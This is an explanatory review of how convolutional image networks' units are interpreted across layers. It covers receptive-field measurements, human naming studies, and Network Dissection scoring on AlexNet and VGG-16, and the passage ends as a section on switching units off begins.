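# Layer depth and the abstraction of learned visual concepts: from colour and texture to objects

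## Layers, units and what it means for a concept to be abstract

Image-recognition networks are computer programs that assign a label, such as "tabby cat" or "kitchen", to a photograph. Convolutional neural networks, the most widely used kind during the 2010s, process a picture in a sequence of layers, each working on the output of the layer before it. People who inspect trained networks often report that early layers respond to colours and textures, and later ones to parts, objects and scenes. Testing this claim requires human judges, because a response counts as a response to "dog" or "striped" only if somebody judges that the word fits. The result depends on which images the judges see, which words they may use and what "more abstract" means.

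### Layers, units and activation maps

The usual example is AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used to win the 2012 ImageNet competition, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Its error rate was 16.4%, and *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) reports 26.1% for the runner-up.

AlexNet's first convolutional layer, conv1, receives the image as a grid of 227 by 227 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The layer applies filters to this grid. Each filter is a block of 363 numbers, called weights, that is 11 pixels wide, 11 high and three colours deep. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch of image resembles the pattern of weights. The network repeats this calculation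 at four-pixel steps across and down the image, which gives a 55-by-55 grid of sums. It then sets the negative sums to zero to produce the filter's activation map.

Conv1 has 96 filters and so 96 activation maps, or channels. A unit is one such channel, produced by applying one learned filter at every position of the image. Some papers call it a neuron or a feature map. A unit that responds to a boundary between red and green does so anywhere in the image, and its activation map shows where. Training starts with random filter weights and adjusts them until the network's final answers match the labels of the training images.

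The 256 units of conv2 take their input from conv1's activation maps rather than directly from the pixels. Each unit's filter covers a small window and combines values from many maps, so the unit can respond to a particular edge next to a particular colour. Conv3 and conv4, with 384 units each, and conv5, with 256, repeat this step. Pooling follows conv1, conv2 and conv5, producing the outputs pool1, pool2 and pool5. It keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood of a map, which shrinks the map and discards some information about exact position. The next two layers, fc6 and fc7, have 4,096 units each and no maps, and lead to the category scores.

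### The receptive field, calculated and measured

A conv1 unit's response at one position depends on only 121 pixels of the image, which form the unit's receptive field at that position. The field widens from layer to layer because every filter covers several positions of the layer below. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) show in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* that each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the step sizes of all earlier layers. In AlexNet, a conv1 unit's field is 11 pixels wide. Pool1 windows cover three positions, spaced four pixels apart, so they add 2 × 4 = 8 pixels and bring the width to 19. Conv2 adds 32 pixels and pool2 another 16, which makes 67. After pool2, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, so conv3, conv4, conv5 and pool5 each add 32, bringing the width to 195. In later networks the calculated field is often larger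 than the image. It is 483 pixels wide for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, and more than 3,000 for Inception-ResNet-v2, from 2016.

These widths are upper limits, because some pixels inside the field may affect the response too little to matter. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, therefore measured the empirical field, the part that noticeably affects the response. They used two networks with AlexNet's architecture. ImageNet-CNN had learned to classify 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 object categories, and Places-CNN to classify 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene.

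For each unit, they selected the images that activated it most strongly from a set of about 200,000. They made roughly 5,000 copies of each image and covered a different spot in every copy with a random patch 11 pixels square, moving the patch three pixels at a time. They then ran the copies through the network and measured how much the unit's response changed from its response to the intact image. A map of these changes shows which region drives the unit, because covering that region changes the response most. Finally, they centred each image's map on the location of the unit's strongest response and averaged the maps.

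| Layer | Units | Activation map | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured width, Places-CNN | Measured width, ImageNet-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

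From pool1 to pool5, the theoretical width of the receptive field grows tenfold, but the measured width grows only fourfold. At pool5 the measured field covers about 14% of the theoretical area, so raters shown a crop of the full theoretical field may well name something outside the part the unit measurably uses. Measured widths also vary more between units in deeper layers, and a pool5 unit on the small side has a field no wider than that of the average conv3 unit. The method cannot resolve detail finer than its 11-pixel patch, and it covers only images that already activate the unit strongly.

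Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that pixels at the edge of the field have little influence because they reach the output by very few routes through the intermediate layers, while central pixels reach it by many. For a one-dimensional image and ten layers with filters two positions wide and all weights equal to one, the field is 11 pixels wide. The middle pixel reaches the output by 252 routes and each end pixel by one. The influence follows the binomial coefficients, which approach a bell curve as layers are added. The width of the curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to that number, so the share of the field with substantial influence shrinks with depth. The proof relies on simplifications, such as filters with the same statistics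 in every layer, but simulated networks with random weights came close to the predicted result. Luo and colleagues measured influence by the change in response to a tiny change in each pixel, so their widths are not interchangeable with those measured by covering patches of the image.

Receptive field size is a poor guide to what a unit responds to. The two networks in the table have nearly identical receptive fields, but their late layers respond most strongly to different images. Of the 100 images that most strongly activated fc7 in ImageNet-CNN, 78 were object photographs from ImageNet, compared with 24 of the top 100 for Places-CNN.

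### Where the layered picture comes from

Researchers could already inspect the filters in conv1 by displaying their weights as small colour images. Later filters apply to activation maps, so their weights can't be displayed this way. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus addressed this by running a network backwards. They passed an image through it, kept a single activation in the layer of interest and set the others to zero. To reverse the pooling, they returned each value to its original position, which they had recorded during the forward pass. They then removed negative values, applied the layer's filters in flipped form, and repeated these steps until they reached the pixels. The result resembles a fragment of the original image and highlights the structures that contributed most to the activation.

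They printed the nine strongest activations for a random selection of units in this form, next to the corresponding image patches. They wrote that layer 2 responds to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, while layer 3 captures textures such as mesh, and also text. Layer 4 is more specific to particular classes, with units for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 shows entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varying poses.

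This very influential description rests on Zeiler and Fergus's interpretation of their own pictures. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, identifies this as a major limitation of visualisation in general, because the interpretation is subjective and usually comes from the people who devised the method. Zeiler and Fergus did run one check, in which they slid a grey square across an image and found that a unit's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the reconstruction. This supports their account of which part of the image drives the unit, but it does not show whether "dog face" is the right name for what is there.

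### Six categories and three senses of "abstract"

To measure how concepts change from layer to layer, researchers have to sort units' responses into categories. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues asked online workers to name what a unit responds to and to place the name in one of six groups. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used a different set of six in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. These were the categories of Broden, a collection of labelled images that they assembled to match units with concepts automatically. Broden's categories, which are colour, texture, material, part, object and scene, have since become the usual list.

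| Broden category | Number of concepts | Nearest group in the 2014 study, with its examples |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 11 | Simple elements and colours (horizontal lines, blue) |
| Texture | 47 | Materials and textures (wood, square grid) |
| Material | 32 | Materials and textures (wood, square grid) |
| none | – | Regions and surfaces (road, grass) |
| Part | 234 | Object parts (head, leg) |
| Object | 584 | Objects (car, person) |
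| Scene | 468 | Scenes (kitchen, corridor) |

The 2014 study ranked its groups from low-level to high-level and defined a unit's "level of abstraction" as the group that contained the unit's name. In this sense of the word, a unit's abstraction depends on the vocabulary as much as on the unit.

Another sense of "abstract" is tolerance to changes in appearance. A unit that responds to a dog whatever its position, size and pose is more abstract than one that responds to a dog only in profile, even though both might be labelled "dog". Researchers can measure tolerance without naming what a unit responds to. Zeiler and Fergus shifted, scaled and rotated five images and measured how the responses changed in the first layer and the seventh, which is the last before the category scores. Small changes altered the first layer's responses drastically and the seventh's much less, but rotation still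 disturbed the network's output unless the object had rotational symmetry. Neuroscientists treat tolerance as a quantity in its own right. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, a study of cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's visual pathway, defines it as the degree to which a cell keeps its preferences among shapes when size, position or orientation changes. Because the researchers measured selectivity and tolerance separately, they could discover that the more selective cells were also more tolerant.

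People also call a layer more abstract when its units respond to larger or more complex patterns. In a convolutional network, some of the growth in pattern size follows from the architecture, because receptive fields necessarily widen with depth. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) measured complexity separately from category in vision transformers, a later type of network in which even the first layer can combine information from the whole image. An automatic scorer rated the complexity of the five images that activated each unit most strongly. The average score rose with depth in every model except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and rose again at the end. However, the scores apply to whole images, and a unit may respond to a small, plain patch of a cluttered image.

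Studies often switch between these senses. In the Network Dissection paper, Zhou and colleagues expected deeper layers to represent concepts of greater "visual complexity". They counted the units that matched object and scene names, and concluded that depth favours concepts with "higher semantic complexity". The count concerns categories of name, and nobody had measured how complex the patterns were.

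A unit that responds to grass can be abstract in one sense but not in another. Zeiler and Fergus displayed a layer-5 unit whose nine image patches seem to have little in common. The reconstructions show that it responds to the grass in the background, whatever is in front. It therefore tolerates a lot of variation, at least in the foreground. The pattern it detects is probably simple, since grass is a repetitive green texture and a small piece of lawn looks much like a large one. Its category depends on which list is used. In the 2014 scheme, grass is a region or surface, halfway up the ranking. Broden has no such category, and a rater could defend calling grass a texture, a material or an object. This late-layer unit could therefore count as evidence for or against the layered picture.

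Other units show the opposite pattern, with object names but rather narrow tolerance. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) found fifteen of these units in pool5 of Places-CNN: six for lamps, each tuned to one type of lamp, and nine for people, each tuned to a certain scale or activity. The Network Dissection paper even lists two object units in conv1, where the receptive field is 11 pixels wide, enough for little more than an edge or a blob of colour.

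### Four things called human agreement

"Agreement with humans" is as loose a phrase as "abstract", and studies use it for four measurements. In the simplest, raters vote on whether a word or phrase is an acceptable description of a unit's top-activating images. Inter-rater agreement measures whether different raters make the same judgement. In forced-choice tests, people pick which of two images activates the unit strongly, and their accuracy shows whether they understand the unit well enough to predict its response. In odd-one-out tests, people choose the least similar of three images, and their choices are used to compare human similarity judgements with a layer's similarities, which shows whether the layer as a whole groups images as people do.

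A good score on one of these measures does not guarantee a good score on the others. For example, raters agree perfectly when they all reject a label. In the Network Dissection study, three raters described each unit, and where they disagreed, Zhou and colleagues kept the most confident rater's description. Later raters voted only on that description, so a high share of yes votes can hide the earlier disagreement. Raters may also be right to accept "dog" as the label for fifteen patches and still fail to predict how the unit responds to a fur rug.

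Two representations can have the same distances between images but differ in how many named concepts their units match. Zhou and colleagues used a random rotation to replace the 256 units of conv5 with 256 mixtures of them. Rotation preserves every distance between images, so any comparison with human similarity judgements that uses those distances would give the same result as before. However, far fewer distinct concepts matched a unit after the rotation.

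## Asking people to name what a unit responds to

The most direct way to find out what a unit responds to is to show people the images that activate it most and ask them to name what it responds to. In 2014 Zhou and colleagues did this for layers from pool1 to pool5 of Places-CNN and ImageNet-CNN, versions of AlexNet trained on scenes and objects respectively.

### The 2014 task, step by step

For each unit, the researchers took the 60 images that activated it most strongly. They segmented each image using the unit's activation map and measured receptive field, leaving only the strongly activating region. According to Zhou's slides, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, they then cropped the segmented images and sent them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

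The worker first wrote down the theme that the 60 images had in common, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines", and then marked the images that did not fit it. Finally, the worker assigned the theme to one of the six groups, which run from simple elements and colours up to scenes. To catch workers who clicked without looking, Zhou and colleagues included three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and workers could not submit their answers until they had marked all three as misfits. This check does little to detect a poor name, because images so far from the theme are easy to reject under almost any name.

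The precision of a unit is the percentage of its images that the worker accepted as fitting the name. If 45 of 60 images fit, precision is 75%. Zhou and colleagues kept only units above 75% when they compared layers, so this unit would need one more fitting image to be included. Among the pool5 units of Places-CNN, one that a worker named "legs" had a precision of 96%, "ocean" 93%, "lamps" 84% and "pool table" 70%.

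The "pool table" unit therefore drops out of the comparison, although its name is specific and plausible. Every pool table is also a table, so the name "table" would have fitted at least as many of the 60 images and might have raised the unit's precision above the threshold. Precision is thus biased towards vague names. The same worker also chooses the name and decides which images fit it, so the score measures how consistently one person applied a name, not whether another person would have chosen it.

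### What workers named in each layer

About 60% of the units in each layer passed the threshold, so the results by category leave out about 40%. Given the layer sizes, roughly 58 units passed in pool1, 154 each in pool2 and pool5, and 230 each in conv3 and conv4. Zhou and colleagues graph average precision by layer but do not state the values. The steady pass rate suggests that late units were not much easier to name than early ones, and that depth mainly changed which names workers gave.

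In both networks, pool1 and pool2 had more units that responded to simple elements and colours, while conv4 and pool5 had more that responded to objects and scenes. ImageNet-CNN had more units for simple elements, colours and object parts than Places-CNN, and the object-part units were most common around conv4. Places-CNN had more units for objects and scenes, even though it was trained without object labels.

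In pool5, Places-CNN has many more units that detect objects than ImageNet-CNN does. Zhou and colleagues write that 115 of the 256 units in Places-CNN did not detect objects, which leaves 141 that did. Zhou's slides give 151 for Places-CNN and 59 for ImageNet-CNN. The difference is probably because scenes are made of objects, while objects are made of parts. Fifteen units in ImageNet-CNN responded to dogs, and several more responded to dogs' bodies or legs. In Places-CNN, fifteen units responded to buildings.

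Zhou and colleagues also compared the names with data that the workers had not seen. They matched the names by hand to the object labels in SUN, a database of 8,220 scene photographs in which people had outlined and labelled the objects. The number of pool5 units for an object in Places-CNN correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in SUN. The correlation rose to 0.84 when they instead counted the scene categories for which that object was the most informative clue. Many pool5 units were good at picking out the outlined objects. This is decent evidence that the object names reflect the network as well as the workers' naming habits. The evidence doesn't cover names such as "horizontal lines", for which SUN has no outlines.

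### Free text or a fixed list

Zhou and colleagues let workers write anything because a fixed list could bias the answers or hide an unexpected property. But people use different words for the same images, so somebody has to decide which differences matter.

Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) show how large these differences can be in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. Their method, ACE, cuts images into segments and groups those that a network represents similarly. Thirty people had to pick out such a group from a random set of segments and describe it in one word. On average, 55% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". In the 2014 scheme, "person" is an object and "head" is an object part, so such a difference in wording would move a unit from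 one level of abstraction to another.

Longer answers contain more information but are harder to compare. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) asked workers to summarise in one sentence everything inside the highlighted regions of a unit's top-activating images. The instructions warned that the regions might show several different things, and workers first had to pass a short test in which they chose the best caption for two units. Three people described each unit, and the resulting dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, covers units from seven networks. Descriptions tended to be longer for later layers, but length is a weak sign of abstraction, since later units respond to larger regions that contain more to describe.

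*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) scored automatic labelling methods by how closely their labels matched the human descriptions in this collection. Giving every unit the same label, "depictions", scored better than any of the methods. The authors suspect that noise and disagreement between annotators are to blame, and consider the collection unreliable for comparing methods. The similarity score may also be at fault, because it could favour a word with almost no content even if the human descriptions were good.

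A fixed list avoids most of these problems, but workers can't report anything that is missing from it. *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process* (2019) describes a compromise in three stages. First, an annotator describes every feature freely. Similar labels are then merged, and any label that covers two different properties is split. Finally, the annotator goes through the features again and chooses labels from the finished list, with more than one allowed per feature.

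Either format should let people say that they see no theme. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), the 72 participants named sets of images in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern" if they could not. The three steps of the 2014 task did not offer this option, so a worker who saw no theme had to invent one, and only the precision score could reveal the problem.

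### How many images, how much of each, and who picks the category

One misfit changes precision by less than two percentage points in a list of 60 images, but by eleven in a list of nine, the number that Zeiler and Fergus printed for each unit. But a longer list also includes images that activate the unit less strongly, so precision depends partly on how common the concept is in the image collection. If a unit responds only to pool tables and the collection contains 40 images of them, at least 20 of the unit's top 60 images must show something else, and its precision cannot exceed 67%.

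Cropping an image to the active region stops workers from naming a conspicuous object that the unit ignores, but it can also remove the surroundings they need to recognise what the region shows. Workers may call a green patch "green" or "fabric" when it is cropped, and "lawn" when they can see the house behind it. Highlighting the region inside the full image, as Hernandez and colleagues did, makes workers more likely to describe the house instead.

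The worker's choice of category matters most for the claim about layers, because the study compares these categories across layers. Zhou and colleagues left the choice to the person who had just seen the images. This helps with ambiguous names such as "windows", which could refer to a grid pattern or to parts of a building, but the category then depends on one worker's understanding of terms such as "region" and "surface". It would be safer to have several people categorise each name while viewing the images, without telling them the layer, and to report how often they agree. Hiding the layer is difficult, though, because patches from early layers are visibly smaller.

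### Depth and patch size increase together

In Places-CNN, the average measured receptive field is only 18 pixels wide at pool1 and covers about sixteen times as many pixels at pool5. Few people could recognise a kitchen in a patch as small as those at pool1. People might therefore give units in the early layers names such as "blue" and "horizontal lines" simply because the patches are too small to show anything else.

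This is partly because a pool1 unit's window is too small for it to respond to a whole dog that fills the photograph, so workers are right not to call it a dog unit. But the finding would then be about the width of the unit's window rather than its layer's depth, and workers might also give object names to units in a shallow layer with wide filters. Workers may also fail to recognise an eye or a wheel in a tiny patch, even if the unit reliably picks it out.

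The two networks have nearly identical measured receptive fields, so patch size cannot explain why Places-CNN has more than twice as many object units in pool5 as the other network, and training must matter. Because patches grow with depth in both networks, comparing them does not show how much of the change from pool1 to pool5 comes from depth rather than patch size.

A study could separate the two in several ways:

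- **Compare units with equal fields.** Fields about 60 pixels wide occur in conv3, conv4 and pool5. If object names still become more common from conv3 to pool5 among units of this size, patch size is not the whole explanation.
- **Cut late patches down.** Pool1 fields are too small to match with later ones, but workers could see pool5 patches trimmed to 18 pixels around the strongest response. If they then write mostly colours and lines, small patches alone are enough to produce the names typical of early layers.
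- **Shrink the photographs.** Whole objects would then fit into a pool1 field, and workers could judge the same region in the sharp original. If they still name colours and edges, neither the unit's window nor the workers' eyesight is to blame.

### Two later studies of agreement between namers

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) examined whether five annotators agreed on names for what a bird-recognition network responds to. For each of 12 species, they trained a small additional network that condensed 4,096 units of a late layer into five features. They then mapped the image regions behind the features that mattered most for each decision, producing between 73 and 170 maps per species.

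Five annotators sorted the maps into groups and named the groups. They did not know which feature had produced which map, and they could leave maps out. For most species, they left out between 20% and 40% of the maps, and all five usually agreed on whether to name a map. The number of maps that two annotators both named, divided by the number that at least one of them named, averaged 0.79.

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues paired each group from one annotator with the best match from another. On average, 78% of the maps that both had named fell into matching groups, or 91% when one annotator's group could correspond to several of the other's. Weighted by the number of shared maps, only 57% of the one-to-one matches had names with the same meaning, such as "beak" and "nose". This rose to 98% when the count also included names where one contains the other, such as "wing" and "wing and eye". For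 two species, exact agreement on names ranged from zero for one pair of annotators to complete for another. People can evidently sort images alike while naming them differently, so a study that compares only words will underestimate how much they agree.

The annotators also often divided the maps of a single feature among several groups. On average, the largest group covered between 48% and 58% of a feature's named maps, depending on the annotator. In the 2014 task, a worker had to choose one theme and mark everything else as a misfit, so low precision there could mean that a unit responds to two clear themes rather than to none.

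Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, compared three methods that use a network's responses to group similar image regions. ACE crops and resizes image segments before grouping them. MCD groups positions on an activation map, which produces blocky regions. Their own method, HU-MCD, takes its regions from Segment Anything, a program that outlines objects in images.

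The 41 participants saw an image with one highlighted region and five candidate concepts from the same object class, and chose which concept the region belonged to. They could choose up to three, or none. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words. Grobrügge and colleagues converted the descriptions into word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts, and calculated the vectors' average similarity.

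| Method | Regions assigned correctly | Concepts recognised | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| ACE | 43% | 46% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| MCD | 31% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.38 |

For MCD, descriptions of the same concept had a similarity of 0.41, only slightly higher than the 0.38 for descriptions of different concepts. For HU-MCD, the gap was 0.21. Participants recognised half of MCD's concepts but described them in much the same words and could rarely tell them apart. The similarity scores cover only descriptions from people who said they recognised the concept, so they probably overstate agreement among all participants.

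HU-MCD's high scores are also partly due to how it segments images. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute its more distinct concepts to Segment Anything, which was trained on outlines that people had checked or drawn. Regions with human-made boundaries are easier to name, regardless of how the network uses them.

Neither study varies the layer. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues used one late layer, and nearly all their concepts were parts of birds. Grobrügge and colleagues worked at the end of ResNet-50 because their measure of a concept's importance requires that only linear operations follow the layer. They note that the concepts can be computed at any layer, so the same naming task could be run at several depths. Hernandez and colleagues collected descriptions from several layers but report agreement only for each network as a whole. It is therefore unclear from these studies whether people agree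 more about the names of late units than early ones.

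## Matching units to a dictionary of labelled images

People who name units choose different words for the same images, and the units of every new network have to be named afresh. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced human naming with a fixed collection of images whose contents were already labelled. A program checks whether the regions that activate a unit coincide with the regions that have a particular label. Since nobody has to inspect the unit, the same procedure works for any convolutional layer.

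### The labelled images

The collection, Broden, combines five older ones. Most of the images have pixel-level labels for objects, parts and materials. Texture and scene labels apply to whole images. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names, based on data about how people use those names. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

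Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images, which left 1,197 concepts. The counts by category add up to 1,376, probably because some words belong to two categories. "Skyscraper", for example, is both an object and a scene. The number of examples varies by category, from an average of 59,250 images per colour to 491 per object and 38 per scene.

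### From activation map to score

The procedure for one unit has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit's response exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. A conv5 map has 169 positions, so on average fewer than one position per image passes.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels with weighted averages of the nearest values. The pixels that reach the threshold form the unit's active region.
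4. Compare the active region with the labelled region of every concept and calculate the intersection over union (IoU).
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector.

The score of unit k for concept c is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

where M(x) is the unit's active region in image x, L(x) is the region labelled with the concept, and the bars stand for the number of pixels. The sums run over all images that have at least one label from the concept's category, because the older collections did not all label the same things. Since the formula adds up the pixels before dividing, an image in which a dog fills the frame carries more weight than one with a dog in the distance.

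Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting the different concepts that its detectors match, which they call the number of unique detectors. If six units in a layer match "tree", together they add one to the count.

### How weak a match can be

Suppose a collection has 1,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10 million pixels in total. A unit's active region covers 0.5% of them, which is 50,000 pixels. Suppose that dogs also cover 50,000 pixels. If the two regions share 25,000 pixels, together they cover 75,000, and the IoU is 25,000 / 75,000 = 0.33. The same sum for other overlaps gives:

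| Shared pixels | Share of the active region that lies on dogs | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (expected if the active region were placed at random) | 0.5% | 0.0025 |
| 3,846 | 7.7% | 0.04 |
| 15,966 | 32% | 0.19 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 50,000 | 100% | 1 |

At the cut-off, more than 92% of the active region in this example lies on something other than a dog. The overlap is still about fifteen times what chance would produce, so the unit is selective for dogs, but calling it a "dog detector" overstates how selective it is.

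In practice, most scores are near the low end. MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the scores of all 256 conv5 units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. The highest is 0.19, for a unit that matches "car". The scores have no natural gap at 0.04, since 99 units pass and another 72 score between about 0.025 and 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

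A low IoU doesn't always mean a poor detector. An enlarged 13-by-13 map can't follow the outline of a dog closely, and a unit that responds only to dogs' faces will miss most of each labelled dog.

The formula also favours concepts of a certain size. Every unit's active region covers about 0.5% of the pixels. If a colour covers 12.5% of them, a unit that responds only to that colour scores at most 0.5 / 12.5 = 0.04 and does not qualify. Each pixel is assigned one of eleven colours, so the average colour covers 9% of the pixels and allows a maximum score of about 0.055. Units can therefore hardly qualify for common colours, though they can easily do so for rare ones.

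The choice of a 0.5% threshold affects which concepts units match. In their follow-up paper, Zhou and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.25% to 4% for conv5. Looser thresholds, which count more of a unit's weaker responses, matched more units to colours, textures and large regions. One unit that matched paintings at 0.5% and another that matched horses both became "brown". Zhou and colleagues chose the tight threshold to bring out the specific concepts that a unit prefers, but the same layer can look more like a colour layer or more like an object layer depending on this setting. Part of this shift is arithmetic, since a colour that covers 10% of the pixels can score at most 0.05 at the 0.5% threshold but 0.40 at the 4% threshold.

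### Where human judgement enters

Network Dissection involves human judgement even though nobody names the units. People decided which things in the images to label, where to draw their edges and which category each word belonged to. In Broden, a crosswalk is a part, food is a material, and grass and sky are objects. These decisions apply equally to all layers, which is an advantage over asking a different worker about each unit, but they also determine which concepts the method can find.

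A unit that responds to something with no label, such as Zhou and colleagues' example of "the corner of a room", scores badly however consistent it is. They add that a unit can also fail because it is too specific. One that responds only to the legs of wooden stools covers too little of the region labelled "chair". In both cases the unit counts as uninterpretable, although a person might easily name what it responds to.

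A unit may also get the name of something that only looks similar. One conv4 unit that people described as "horizontal lines" matched "crosswalk", and another that they described as "windows" matched the texture "chequered". On the scale from simple elements to scenes, the first label puts its unit higher than people's description did, and the second puts its unit lower.

Gaps in the dictionary probably affect early layers most. In the 2014 study, about 60% of pool1 units passed the precision test. In MIT CSAIL's *13/96 units covering 7 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, which gives scores for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, only 14% of units pass in conv1, the layer that feeds pool1. Most of the rest most closely match a texture such as "striped", "chequered" or "lacelike", usually with an IoU of about 0.02. Broden has no concept for an edge at a certain angle, so the low count does not show that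 these units lack a consistent theme. Raters also accepted fewer of the automatic labels in conv1 than in conv5.

### AlexNet, layer by layer

Bau and colleagues applied the procedure to all five convolutional layers of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and the other on objects. Colours and textures dominated in conv1 and conv2, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in conv5. The paper presents the counts as charts, but the published scores show two of the layers in more detail.

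| Category | Concepts in Broden | Matched in conv1 (trained on objects) | Matched in conv5 (trained on scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Texture | 47 | 2 | 19 |
| Material | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| Part | 234 | 0 | 4 |
| Object | 584 | 1 | 31 |
| Scene | 468 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 1,197 | 7 | 61 |

The two columns come from different networks, so part of the contrast may be due to training. The result for textures also depends on whether one counts concepts or units. Conv5 matches far more texture concepts than conv1, which is the opposite of what the layered picture suggests. But textures account for 6 of the 13 detector units in conv1 and 36 of the 99 in conv5, so their share of units falls slightly. Colour detectors drop from 6 to 1, and object detectors rise from 1 to 51. The shift from colours to objects is clear on either count, but textures remain common in the last convolutional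 layer.

The size of each category also affects the number of unique detectors. The dictionary has 11 colours and 584 objects, so 96 perfect colour units could match at most 11 concepts, while 96 perfect object units could match 96. A layer whose units shift from colours to objects can therefore gain unique detectors even if the same proportion of its units match something. It might also gain some by chance, since a unit with no clear preference has far more object labels than colour labels to overlap with. Conv5 matches 40% of the textures in the dictionary and 5% of the objects, but these percentages aren't a fair comparison either, because its 256 units could never match all 584 objects.

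A unit that matches an object label may be responding only to colour or texture. The one object unit in conv1 matches "sky", with an IoU of 0.06, but it probably responds to smooth patches of a certain colour, which are often sky. In MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, which covers conv3 of a network trained on scenes, at least 19 of the 101 detectors match grass, trees or sky. Eleven of the 51 object detectors in conv5 match trees or grass. A response to a green or leafy texture could produce many of these matches, and they would still count as objects under Broden's labels. Cars and beds, which also appear among the conv5 matches, are harder to explain this way.

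### All thirteen convolutional layers of VGG-16

A deeper network allows a finer comparison. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues examined VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers (conv1_1 to conv5_3) followed by three fully connected layers. The network had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

Bau and colleagues changed the procedure in three ways. The active region covered the top 1% of responses instead of 0.5%. A segmentation network, a program that outlines and names the contents of an image, replaced the human labels. The dictionary grew to about 1,800 concepts: 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. Most of the parts are artificial, because the team also counted the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object as parts.

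The new dictionary has no textures or scenes, so its counts cannot show whether units shift from textures to objects in deeper layers. Its labels are also less reliable, because they come from a segmentation network whose average IoU was 23% for objects, 29% for parts and 54% for materials. That network learned from labels supplied by people, so human judgement still defines the concepts indirectly.

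Bau and colleagues give exact counts of matched concepts for two layers:

| Category | conv5_1 | conv5_3 (last) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 28 | 51 |
| Parts | 25 | 22 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 |

Of all 13 layers, the last, conv5_3, matched the most objects, and conv5_1 matched the most parts. This fits the idea that a network combines parts into objects. It is stronger evidence than the comparison of conv1 with conv5 in AlexNet because conv5_1 and conv5_3 both have 512 units with 14-by-14 maps. However, the theoretical receptive field is 64 pixels wider in conv5_3, which alone may explain some of the additional objects.

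The last layer of VGG-16 still matches 8 of the 11 colours, compared with only 1 in conv5 of AlexNet. The networks differ in many respects, but the threshold may be partly responsible, because a common colour can score twice as high with the top 1% of responses as with the top 0.5%.

Unit 150 of the last layer matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09, although no training label named airplanes. Bau and colleagues also tested this match on ImageNet photographs, which the network had not seen in training, by using the strength of the unit's peak response to separate two airplane classes from all the others. The balanced accuracy, which gives airplanes and other objects equal weight, was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A unit can evidently be informative about a concept even if its IoU is low.

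### Switching units off

A match between a unit and a label is a correlation. To find out whether the network uses the units, Bau and colleagues forced selected units in the last convolutional layer to output zero, without retraining. They measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others, again on a scale where guessing gives 50%.

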